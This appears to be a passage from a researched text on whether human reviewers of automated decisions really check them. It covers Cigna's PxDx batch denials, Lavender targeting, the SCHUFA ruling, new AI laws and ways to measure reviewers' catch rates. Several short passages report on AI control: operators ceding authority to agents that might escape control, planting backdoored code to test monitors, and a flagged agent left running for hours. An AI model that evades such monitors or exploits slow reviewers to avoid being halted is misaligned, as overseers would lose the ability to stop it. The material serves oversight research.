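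## Sign-offs examined by courts, regulators and reporters

Platforms publish how many posts they remove, but outsiders seldom learn what an individual reviewer saw on the screen. When they do, it is usually because somebody leaked records, sued or talked to a journalist. The best-documented case comes from health insurance and involved software that was little more than a list.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

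In the autumn of 2021, a doctor suspected that Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, had a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors the company employs to review claims, signed the denial letter. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that this director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

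Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checks each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which the company accepts it. Claims that match can go straight to payment. The system marks the others for denial and sends them to a medical director. Former employees told reporters that medical directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors said the claims didn't even include the patient's gender or race.

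The doctors signed denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said. Company documents showed more than 300,000 denials in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work for all the doctors together. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

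A doctor would have had to open a file to object, and the system existed to avoid opening files. Denying a claim through ordinary review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the claims were worth. Medical directors also received a monthly scorecard that showed how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

Debby Day, who reviewed claims at Cigna for 15 years, described similar pressure in slower kinds of review. "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers," she told ProPublica. In early 2022, the company's dashboards listed four minutes for a prior authorization, which is advance approval for an expensive treatment. Colleagues told Day they couldn't do those cases well in four minutes, according to an excerpt of her story republished by PNHP, a physicians' group. Newser's *Whistleblower Calls Out Health Insurer Cigna* (2024) recounts that she retired in 2022 after Cigna put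 her on a performance improvement programme. This is one former employee's account, but it suggests that slow reviewers at Cigna risked being put on such a programme.

Reading the files would also have made little financial sense for Cigna. The company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If it wrongly refuses a $350 claim but always pays when the patient appeals, the mistake costs it $17.50 on average, plus the expense of handling a few appeals, whereas a proper review might cost $200. The patient loses $350 in 19 cases out of 20. Under the decision rule given earlier, a review is therefore worthwhile for the patient but not for the insurer.

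In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the patient's records. Cigna estimated in a company presentation that adding the test to its PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 new refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. It added the test and began refusing these claims automatically. Doctors signed the refusals because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

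Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them. It also said that the reviews take place after treatment, so no patient goes without care. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a spokesperson described PxDx as a way to pay faster for routine, low-cost screenings.

Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong. A carefully written list could be right most of the time. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, but he also said that no doctor or nurse reviewed those claims. If so, the signatures could not have made the list more accurate.

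Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which only a test could have revealed. An outside reviewer who had his medical record overturned the decision seven months after the test. Van Terheyden still had no way of knowing about PxDx. Reporters linked his denial to PxDx through internal documents and former employees.

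### What the lawsuit has established so far

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse its doctors of using PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, because the six plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three of them lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. These requirements are a practical obstacle to challenging a rubber stamp, because the patient receives a letter with a doctor's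 name on it but only the insurer knows what the doctor did.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one named plaintiff, leaving two. By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the two sides were sharing witnesses with a similar case in Connecticut. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

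Legislators have moved faster. Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required a licensed clinician to make any refusal on medical grounds and to consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The second requirement matters more here because licensed doctors were already signing Cigna's refusals. NFP, an insurance broker, describes bills in several other states on AI in coverage decisions.

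### When the score is the decision

A European case raised the question of whether the person at the end of the chain decides anything. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept secret the weights it gave to different facts. EU data protection law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

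In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that when the German credit agency SCHUFA produces a credit score, that is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it didn't make the lending decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The case was decided on a question of law, so it reveals little about how bank employees work day to day. The employee had a score but not the reasons behind it. The case did not establish how long the employee spent on the application, or what the consequences of lending despite the score would have been. The German court that referred the case did find that too low a score almost always led to refusal. The matter came to light only because the applicant kept asking.

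"Draws strongly" has no numerical threshold, and as with override rates, a percentage alone wouldn't show whether a bank defers to the scores or checks them. The judgment concerned a score that one company passed to another, but the court's reasoning could also apply to cases like Lind's. Her handler had little more than a recommendation, so a court might treat that recommendation as the insurer's decision.

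### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Some officers said they had spent about twenty seconds on each person before approving an attack. They mainly checked that the target was a man, because the groups' military wings had no women.

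Checking that the target is a man can catch only one kind of mistake. If the system confuses one man with another, or marks a policeman as a fighter, the target is still a man and the reviewer approves. Checking the target's sex more carefully wouldn't help. Twenty seconds is also very short for deciding whether intelligence about a person's life and contacts shows that they belong to an armed group, though it isn't short for every task. Snapchat's moderators took 18 seconds on average to judge a short text.

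The officers described superiors who pressed them for more targets, which suggests that refusals were unwelcome. The story became public because officers spoke anonymously.

The Israeli military disputed the officers' accounts. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and military directives. Officers could have spent only twenty seconds on a check despite those rules, so the response doesn't settle what they did. The officers' accounts can't show how every unit worked either, and outsiders have had no access to the records that could.

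### What the new laws count as real review

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the article calls automation bias.

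Awareness is the weakest part of the article. Twenty hours of training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan from wrong advice, and a handler who knew about automation bias still would not have had page two on screen. The article also sets no minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors. But the word "effectively" allows a regulator to ask for one, and the duty to design for oversight falls on the system's maker rather than the person signing off.

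Companies originally had until August 2026 to comply with the Act. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, gives December 2027 as the new deadline for most global companies and complains that nobody explains how to comply or how authorities will enforce the rules. The Act doesn't cover military systems, so it would not apply to Lavender.

California's rules on automated decisions cover a tool only if the business uses its output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three-part test for that involvement: the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

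A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as those on insurance, jobs and loans. The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the rules presume that a tool has materially influenced a decision whenever the organisation reviews its score, ranking or recommendation about someone before or during the decision.

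The organisation can rebut this presumption with evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, knew the subject, and had the authority to decide. These are close to the conditions for an effective veto. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with a record of the review, and could not do so after simply hiring the top name on the list.

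An earlier draft made the presumption depend partly on whether the decision agreed with the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that this would penalise a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. The objection is sound for a single case. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95% of cases, and a reviewer who never reads anything agrees in 100%. One agreement therefore raises the odds that the reviewer never reads anything by only about 5%.

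The adopted wording that Staney quotes has no such condition. The presumption now also covers a manager who saw the score and decided against it, though the disagreement counts as evidence in the manager's favour. Crenshaw also complains more broadly that the presumption removes the incentive to have people review anything. That objection seems weaker, since a documented review is still the way to rebut the presumption, although testing reviewers with planted errors would provide better evidence than paperwork.

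If Lind lived in Colorado, the insurer would struggle to show an independent review of other information, because her handler saw a recommendation and a summary. It would have to tell her within 30 days what part the tool had played in the refusal. She could ask for factual errors to be corrected, but that wouldn't help her because the field for long-term staining is accurate. Her best chance would be a new human review, which the insurer would have to finish within 45 days and in which AI "may not assist". The reviewer would have to go back to the plumber's report. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* notes that the August draft generally required such a review only where it was commercially reasonable. As with Cigna's appeals, the review helps only people who ask for it.

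The Colorado General Assembly left another gap that matters for layered pipelines by excluding from the law tools used solely to summarise, organise, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) confirms that the output of such tools can't count as material influence. In Lind's case, though, the decisive fact disappeared at intake, before any recommendation. If the insurer switched off its recommender and kept the intake form and the summary, the handler would probably still refuse the claim, and the insurer could argue that the law no longer applied. A regulator might answer that marking a file "signs of long-term damage: yes" is a classification and goes beyond presenting information.

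For now, these rules are mostly unenforced. Staney reports that only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law and that companies have 60 days to correct a violation. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

### Who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people in automated systems can instead protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation the automation had hidden from them. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors.

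A sign-off seems almost designed to produce this result. If Lind complains, the insurer's log records the handler who pressed "approve" but not the person who left a field off the intake form.

An operator may have had some control and failed to use it, and treating that person as a mere shield for the company would excuse too much. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction, and also Uber's poor supervision and its failure to deal with automation complacency. Prosecutors charged only the driver. This fits the pattern Elish describes, yet the driver could have watched the road. A doctor who signs tens of thousands of denials a month can also refuse to sign, though they would face some consequences.

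Blame can extend beyond the reviewer. The news reports named several of Cigna's doctors, but the patients sued the company. Making reviewers personally liable would make them quicker to reject recommendations, but without the decisive fact, Lind's handler would reject more sound recommendations along with the bad ones.

Many policies let public bodies use risky algorithms provided that a person oversees them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that this requirement offers little protection, because research suggests that people are mostly bad at such oversight. It still reassures the public and makes a faulty system easier to adopt. It can also move responsibility from the officials who bought the system to the staff who use it. Green would make an agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed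 oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny before deployment.

Cigna is a private company, but its history fits the argument. State laws required a doctor's review, and the company could describe a batch signature as one. A former official who helped conceive the programme said that executives had worried about a "legal gray zone" until the legal department approved the idea. California's test for human involvement creates a similar temptation, because a tool with a plausible reviewer falls outside the rules.

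People are sometimes good at oversight. Transcriptionists did well with dictated notes, as did Facebook's reviewers with appeals over the Colombian cartoon. Green can accept this, since he asks for evidence about the particular setting. But these cases are evidence against treating all human oversight as an empty formality.

A harder objection is that an agency might have bought the system even without the oversight duty. In that case, even a poor reviewer may stop a few mistakes and gives people someone to complain to. Oversight rules do harm through legitimacy only when they lead an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, and nobody has measured how often that happens. Green's proposal could also delay useful tools such as the lung pathology model, which helped pathologists overall even though they often failed to resist its errors. A hospital could answer this objection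 by defending the tool on its accuracy, without relying on the pathologist in its safety case.

Evidence of good oversight can also go out of date. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that escape human control, reports that operators review agents' output less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority they never intended to give. Reviewers whom an agency tested before launch might therefore be much less critical a year later. Colorado's rules partly avoid this problem by focusing on the person who made the particular decision.

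### Why the cases can't be counted

None of these cases shows how common rubber-stamping is. Muney said his team had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare, and insurance executives told ProPublica that similar systems existed across the industry. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it used one. Only some of Cigna's claims went through PxDx, and the share is unknown.

Whether a case becomes public also has little to do with how typical it is. Van Terheyden was a physician with the knowledge and patience to appeal twice over $350. McClune mentions contractors who lost their jobs grading answers for OpenAI because they had let AI do the grading. The company caught them, but a contractor who hid it better would appear in the records as a diligent human reviewer.

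Reporters are also drawn to extreme numbers. Cigna's 1.2-second figure made headlines, but it was available only because the company tracked it. If another insurer's doctors spent four minutes on a summary that left out the decisive fact, they might approve just as many wrong refusals, but the time records would look respectable.

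## Measuring whether reviewers can still stop an error

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers would stop a bad case, but not from their approval rate. As the formula given earlier shows, the override rate (*r*) mixes the share of bad cases (*e*), the catch rate (*h*) and the false alarm rate (*f*):

*r* = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The two handlers in the earlier example shared a queue. If the queues differ as well, an override rate of 3% fits both a perfect reviewer and a nearly useless one. These two each see 10,000 cases:

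| | Perfect reviewer | Nearly useless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases in the queue | 300 (*e* = 3%) | 1,000 (*e* = 10%) |
| Bad cases rejected | 300 (*h* = 100%) | 100 (*h* = 10%) |
| Good cases rejected | 0 (*f* = 0) | 198 (*f* = 2.2%) |
| All rejections | 300 | 298 |
| Bad cases approved | 0 | 900 |

The second reviewer approves errors that make up 9% of the whole queue.

The override rate, *r*, is more useful once someone has separately measured the machine's error rate, *e*. The catch rate, *h*, is then at most *r*/*e*, because *e* × *h* can't be larger than *r*. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers override 3%, they catch at most 30% of its errors, and they reach 30% only if every override is right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI that builds and tests software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured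 error rate above zero is not reviewing. This holds only over enough cases, since with a 2% error rate, a reviewer has a 36% chance of meeting no errors in 50 cases.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The second condition matters more, because reviewers should routinely agree with a system that is accurate.

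### How many errors to plant

The most direct test is to plant errors and see whether reviewers catch them. In Anthropic's experiment, which did this, testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. The ICO's *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, suggests a similar test called "mystery shopping", which gives reviewers deliberately misleading information.

If reviewers catch a share *h* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*). It is widest when *h* is 50%. A margin of ten percentage points then requires

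*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 96.

Estimating the share of errors that reviewers catch to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes 384 planted errors. With only 20, the margin is about 22 points, so a team that caught half of them might have a true catch rate anywhere from 28% to 72%.

An insurer that plants one error per 100 cases needs 9,600 cases to plant 96 errors. Twelve handlers who each review 40 cases a day would finish in four weeks, but one handler would need about a year. The insurer can therefore learn much more about its team than about any one person. The errors must also differ, because 96 copies of one mistake mostly measure how hard that mistake is to spot. A separate figure for omissions requires 96 planted omissions.

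### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have done this for decades with threat image projection, in which software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* lists making threats less rare, giving screeners feedback and measuring their performance as the three purposes.

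*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed nearly 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the X-ray. Screeners caught 79% of the real items. Those who did better on the fakes also did better in the covert tests, so the fakes measure something useful. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes, so a score of 90% on those doesn't mean someone would catch 90% of real bombs.

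The researchers also asked how many fakes it takes to tell a good screener from a weak one. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for comparing groups. Showing *k* times as many fakes raises a reliability of *R* to *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*), so doubling them would give about 0.82. It is a coincidence that 93 is close to 96, because a catch rate can be precise without showing which screeners are better.

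By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 required 189 fake images. Catch rates had risen so high that most screeners were hard to tell apart. The screeners may have improved or learned to recognize the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy images when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

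Some planted threats are also easier to spot because they look artificial. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 screeners examined images from a set of 600 that an airport's system had produced. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything else, such as a bomb askew in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were all straight. Screeners found these threats more easily, but the researchers estimate that eliminating the flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Simple bags had a much larger effect on the results. The detection rate was about ten percentage points lower without them, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. An insurer that plants its errors in short, tidy claims would similarly overestimate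 how well its handlers catch real ones.

Planting errors also makes bad cases more common. The airport aimed to put fakes in 2.9% of bags, so screeners saw one in roughly every 35, whereas real bombs almost never appear. People miss rare targets more often, so the fakes probably improve the performance they are meant to measure. This is useful if the fakes run all year, because screeners then look for real bombs under the same conditions. But an insurer that plants errors for only one month a year measures its reviewers when they are more alert than usual. The distortion is larger when real errors are rarer. Adding ten planted errors to 1,000 cases makes bad cases about one and a half times as common if 20 were already bad, but eleven times as common if only one was.

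Feedback can also mislead screeners. When a screener flags a real threat, the system reports that there is no fake one. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who has only ever seen fake threats may take this to mean that the bag is safe. This is one reason they want airports to keep the covert tests.

The airport's data also didn't record false alarms. Its system counted rejected bags, but this count couldn't be used as a measure of false alarms because many of those bags had liquids or electronics packed incorrectly. The rise in catch rates could therefore mean that screeners got better at detection or that they rejected bags more readily. An audit needs known good cases as well as known bad ones so that it can measure false alarms.

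### Planting errors where errors begin

The insurer could test its handlers by changing the amount in a finished summary to €42,000 when the form beside it shows €4,200. A handler only needs to pay attention to catch this. Lind's handler could pass such a test every time and still approve the refusal of her claim, because nothing on the screen contradicted the refusal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more generally that people can't reliably catch AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

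Some tests should therefore start with a complete file at intake, including files whose correct answer depends on an easily lost fact, like the one on page two of the plumber's report. In the earlier example of 200 bad refusals, reviewers would catch 70% of errors planted on the screen with the decisive fact visible, but 37% of errors followed from the start of the chain. Out of 96 errors, they would catch 67 in the first test and 36 in the second.

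*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes a test of oversight at companies whose AI agents do AI research. An auditor would plant flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. Testing the people alone would miss most of the problem, because even perfect reviewers might never see a planted flaw. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and staff read about 50 of them.

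Outside testers have planted failures to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published equivalent for the human reviewers behind those monitors. They point to a similar practice in American clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. They also expect such tests to overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

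Starting the test at intake takes more trap claims because the pipeline will often get the answer right. If it wrongly refuses only one trap claim in three, the insurer needs 288 claims to produce 96 bad recommendations. An easier test is to delete the decisive line from a good summary and leave the file intact. This shows whether handlers go back to the file, provided they can open it. If they can't, the missed error is a fault in the pipeline and shouldn't count against anyone's score.

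Varying the instructions given to reviewers can help explain a low catch rate. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, starts from a verified reference, introduces one known change, and compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. An insurer could run the same comparison with two groups of handlers. If the catch rate rises from 20% to 80% when handlers are told that something may be wrong, they have the evidence and skill to catch the error but don't normally use them. If it stays at 20%, asking them to concentrate won't help.

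### Reviewing a random sample again

Planted errors include only the mistakes that someone thought of. To find others, an organisation can have a second person decide a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the machine's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

A small sample is enough to tell the two reviewers in the table apart. About 9.3% of the second reviewer's approvals are wrong, so a sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.907⁵⁰) of containing at least one error, while the perfect reviewer's approvals would contain none. A larger sample, drawn separately from approvals and rejections, also shows what share of real errors the reviewer catches. If the results imply 900 bad cases among the approvals and 100 among the rejections, the reviewer caught 10% of them.

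The second person needs the original documents. A blind reviewer who saw only Lind's summary would also refuse her claim, and the audit would record that two careful people agreed.

Second reviewers also make mistakes. If 15 of 1,000 approvals are wrong, a second reviewer might find 14 of them but also object to 5% of the 985 sound ones, or about 49. About 49 of the 63 disagreements would then be the second reviewer's errors, so a third person has to settle the disagreements before anyone calculates a catch rate.

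Trials of blind re-review in AI pipelines are hard to find. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a related proposal that companies record, for random subsets of AI-generated work, whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped the reviewer, and when any defects came to light. These records would connect reviews to later failures, but a review that missed a defect would still count as a success if nobody discovered the defect.

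### Times, opened files and rejections that hold

Ordinary logs can supplement these tests. For review times, the whole distribution matters more than the average. A handler who spends a minute on every claim has the same average as one who spends 5 seconds on nine claims out of ten and just over nine minutes on the tenth. The second pattern may be sensible if the long reviews go to the difficult claims, but it is worrying if the times are unrelated to the length or difficulty of the file.

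If the evidence on page two takes a minute to read, a handler who approves after ten seconds hasn't read it. A long review time proves much less, since the handler may have been on the phone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, and checking decision records for missing evidence.

A log of opened files is similarly one-sided, but when used with planted errors, it can help explain why a reviewer approved one without comment. It shows whether the reviewer never opened the page that revealed the error, opened it and approved anyway, or had no such page to open.

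Reviewers' activity and confidence are poor substitutes for measuring the share of errors they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose the particular defect.

The organisation should also track rejected cases to their final outcome. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. If handlers reject 70% of bad refusals but 40% of those return to the queue and go out anyway, the sign-off has stopped only 42% of all bad refusals.

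A rejection can also take effect too late. Pistillo and colleagues recount an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. A record of only the flag and the start of the review would look excellent, even though the agent could have kept working for hours. Regular drills that time a halt from the order to the stop would reveal such delays.

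### Asking for the case against an approval

Another test is to ask reviewers about something they have approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI research, which resemble a thesis defence. Independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the team responsible at short notice. The auditors ask what the work does, why its designers chose that approach and how it fails, and the team may not use AI to generate its answers. If the team can't explain an important part, any release that depends on the work has to wait.

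If a share *q* of all the work would fail an audit, *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits when *q* is 25% and 90 when *q* is 5%. Estimating the failure rate is much harder than finding a single failure. No laboratory has yet piloted the audits.

An insurer could use a shorter version. The day after an approval, an auditor asks the handler for the best argument against it and the evidence that ruled that argument out. Lind's handler might suggest that the staining came from another leak, and would then have to admit that nobody had checked. "The plumber could be wrong" is a weaker answer because it applies to any claim. A good answer shows only that the handler understands the case, since people can describe an objection and still defer to the machine. Some experts also recognise errors they struggle to explain,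 so a poor answer is a reason to look further.

### Costs, trust and gaming

Suppose an insurer's handlers review 20,000 claims a year at four minutes each, or about 1,330 hours. Writing 200 realistic planted errors at an hour each takes 200 hours, and reviewing them takes 13. Rechecking 300 approvals against the full files, at 20 minutes each, takes another 100. Altogether, the audit takes nearly a quarter as much time as the regular reviews. Reusing the planted errors would save time until handlers began to recognise them. The insurer also has to make sure that approving a planted error never triggers a real letter or payment.

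Reviewers may resent hidden tests, especially if their jobs depend on the results. The airport's screeners knew about the fakes. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score affects an individual. In the last half-year of their data, reaching that level would have taken 324 fakes per screener, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer. Ranking them would have penalized some screeners for results that were due to chance.

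Bodkin and colleagues oppose disciplining people who fail a comprehension audit, partly to reduce the temptation to cram or cheat. But they also cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An organisation can maintain accountability without disciplining individuals by giving each person private feedback and attaching consequences to the team's result, such as a smaller workload or a halt to automatic approvals.

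Any single measure is easy to game. Handlers who are timed can leave a claim open while they do something else, and handlers whose clicks are logged can open every document without reading it. A handler judged only on planted errors can simply reject more claims. Someone who rejects 30% of claims at random will catch about 30% of the planted errors, so the false alarm rate should be reported with the catch rate. Managers can also cheat by planting obvious mistakes or running the test on a quiet morning, so the person who chooses the errors shouldn't report to the person who runs the queue.

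## Trials of what the reviewer sees, and when

An insurer that can measure its handlers' catch rate can also test whether a different review screen raises it. Researchers have tried hiding the machine's answer until reviewers give their own, showing an explanation with the answer, and linking the answer to its sources. Each change mainly addresses one of the three failures described earlier: not looking, deferring, or missing context. Several of the more promising ideas have not been tested directly.

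| Change to the screen | Failure it addresses | Direct trial with wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides first or has to pause | Deferring | Yes, mixed results |
| Written explanation | Deferring, if it makes checking easy | Yes, mixed results |
| Links to sources | Missing context | Yes, but very small |
| List of facts the summary left out | Missing context | No |
| Machine-written case against approval | Deferring | Not for sign-offs |
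| Warning about uncertainty | Not looking | Yes |
| Warning that pipeline stages disagree | Not looking | No |
| One approval for a whole plan or batch | Not looking | No comparison with approving each action |

### Deciding before the answer appears

In Buçinca and colleagues' *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave suggestions that were right for three out of four meals. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer. They had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask to see it.

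When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using a forcing design and 49% for people without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. It also cut the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. In both AI groups, about a quarter of answers rejected the suggestion but named another wrong ingredient. Those errors would matter less in a sign-off where rejecting a case only means that someone opens the file.

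Across all meals, though, accuracy barely changed, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that the forcing designs made people less willing to follow correct advice.

On these rough figures, forcing is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. That threshold falls to about 6% if missing an error is four times as bad as spoiling a correct answer. In the invented insurer's queue, 2% of recommendations are wrong, so a forced pause on every claim would do more harm than good. A pause only on claims with the burst-hose line, where about 9% are wrong, could be worth it. Experienced handlers might spoil fewer correct answers than Buçinca's participants,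 who found the right ingredient only 42% of the time without help.

People found the forcing designs more complex, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people assign to language models, mentions later work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

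People move towards an AI's answer even when they have an opinion of their own. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared participants' own estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue images with the estimates they gave with AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, so someone who would have said 30% alone and was shown an AI estimate of 70% would answer about 50%. They moved further under time pressure. Splitting the difference can be sensible when both estimates are equally good, but a claims handler reviewing a refusal has to either approve or reject it.

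A less strict version of judging first is to show reviewers the evidence before the summary. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to consider buying four Amazon products for a friend. Participants read an AI summary and customer reviews in either order, and the two sometimes contradicted each other. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews had helped them more, even when the summary had influenced them more.

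An opinion about a dog leash can't be right or wrong, so the experiment measures influence and doesn't directly measure whether people catch errors. Everyone also saw both sources. Still, the experiment suggests that Lind's handler should see the plumber's report before the recommendation, which would add perhaps a minute or two of reading.

Reviewers may not like that order. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues had ten developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar review one code change with an AI summary up front and another with an assistant that answered only when asked. They designed the second version partly because automatic highlights can make reviewers miss other lines, as in Tufano's experiment. The developers generally preferred the summary up front, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. Omissions from the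 summary would also be hardest to notice in those changes. The study didn't count the errors the developers caught.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 proposals from a global health competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts and 156 were not. Some worked without AI, some saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail each proposal, and some also saw its written reasons.

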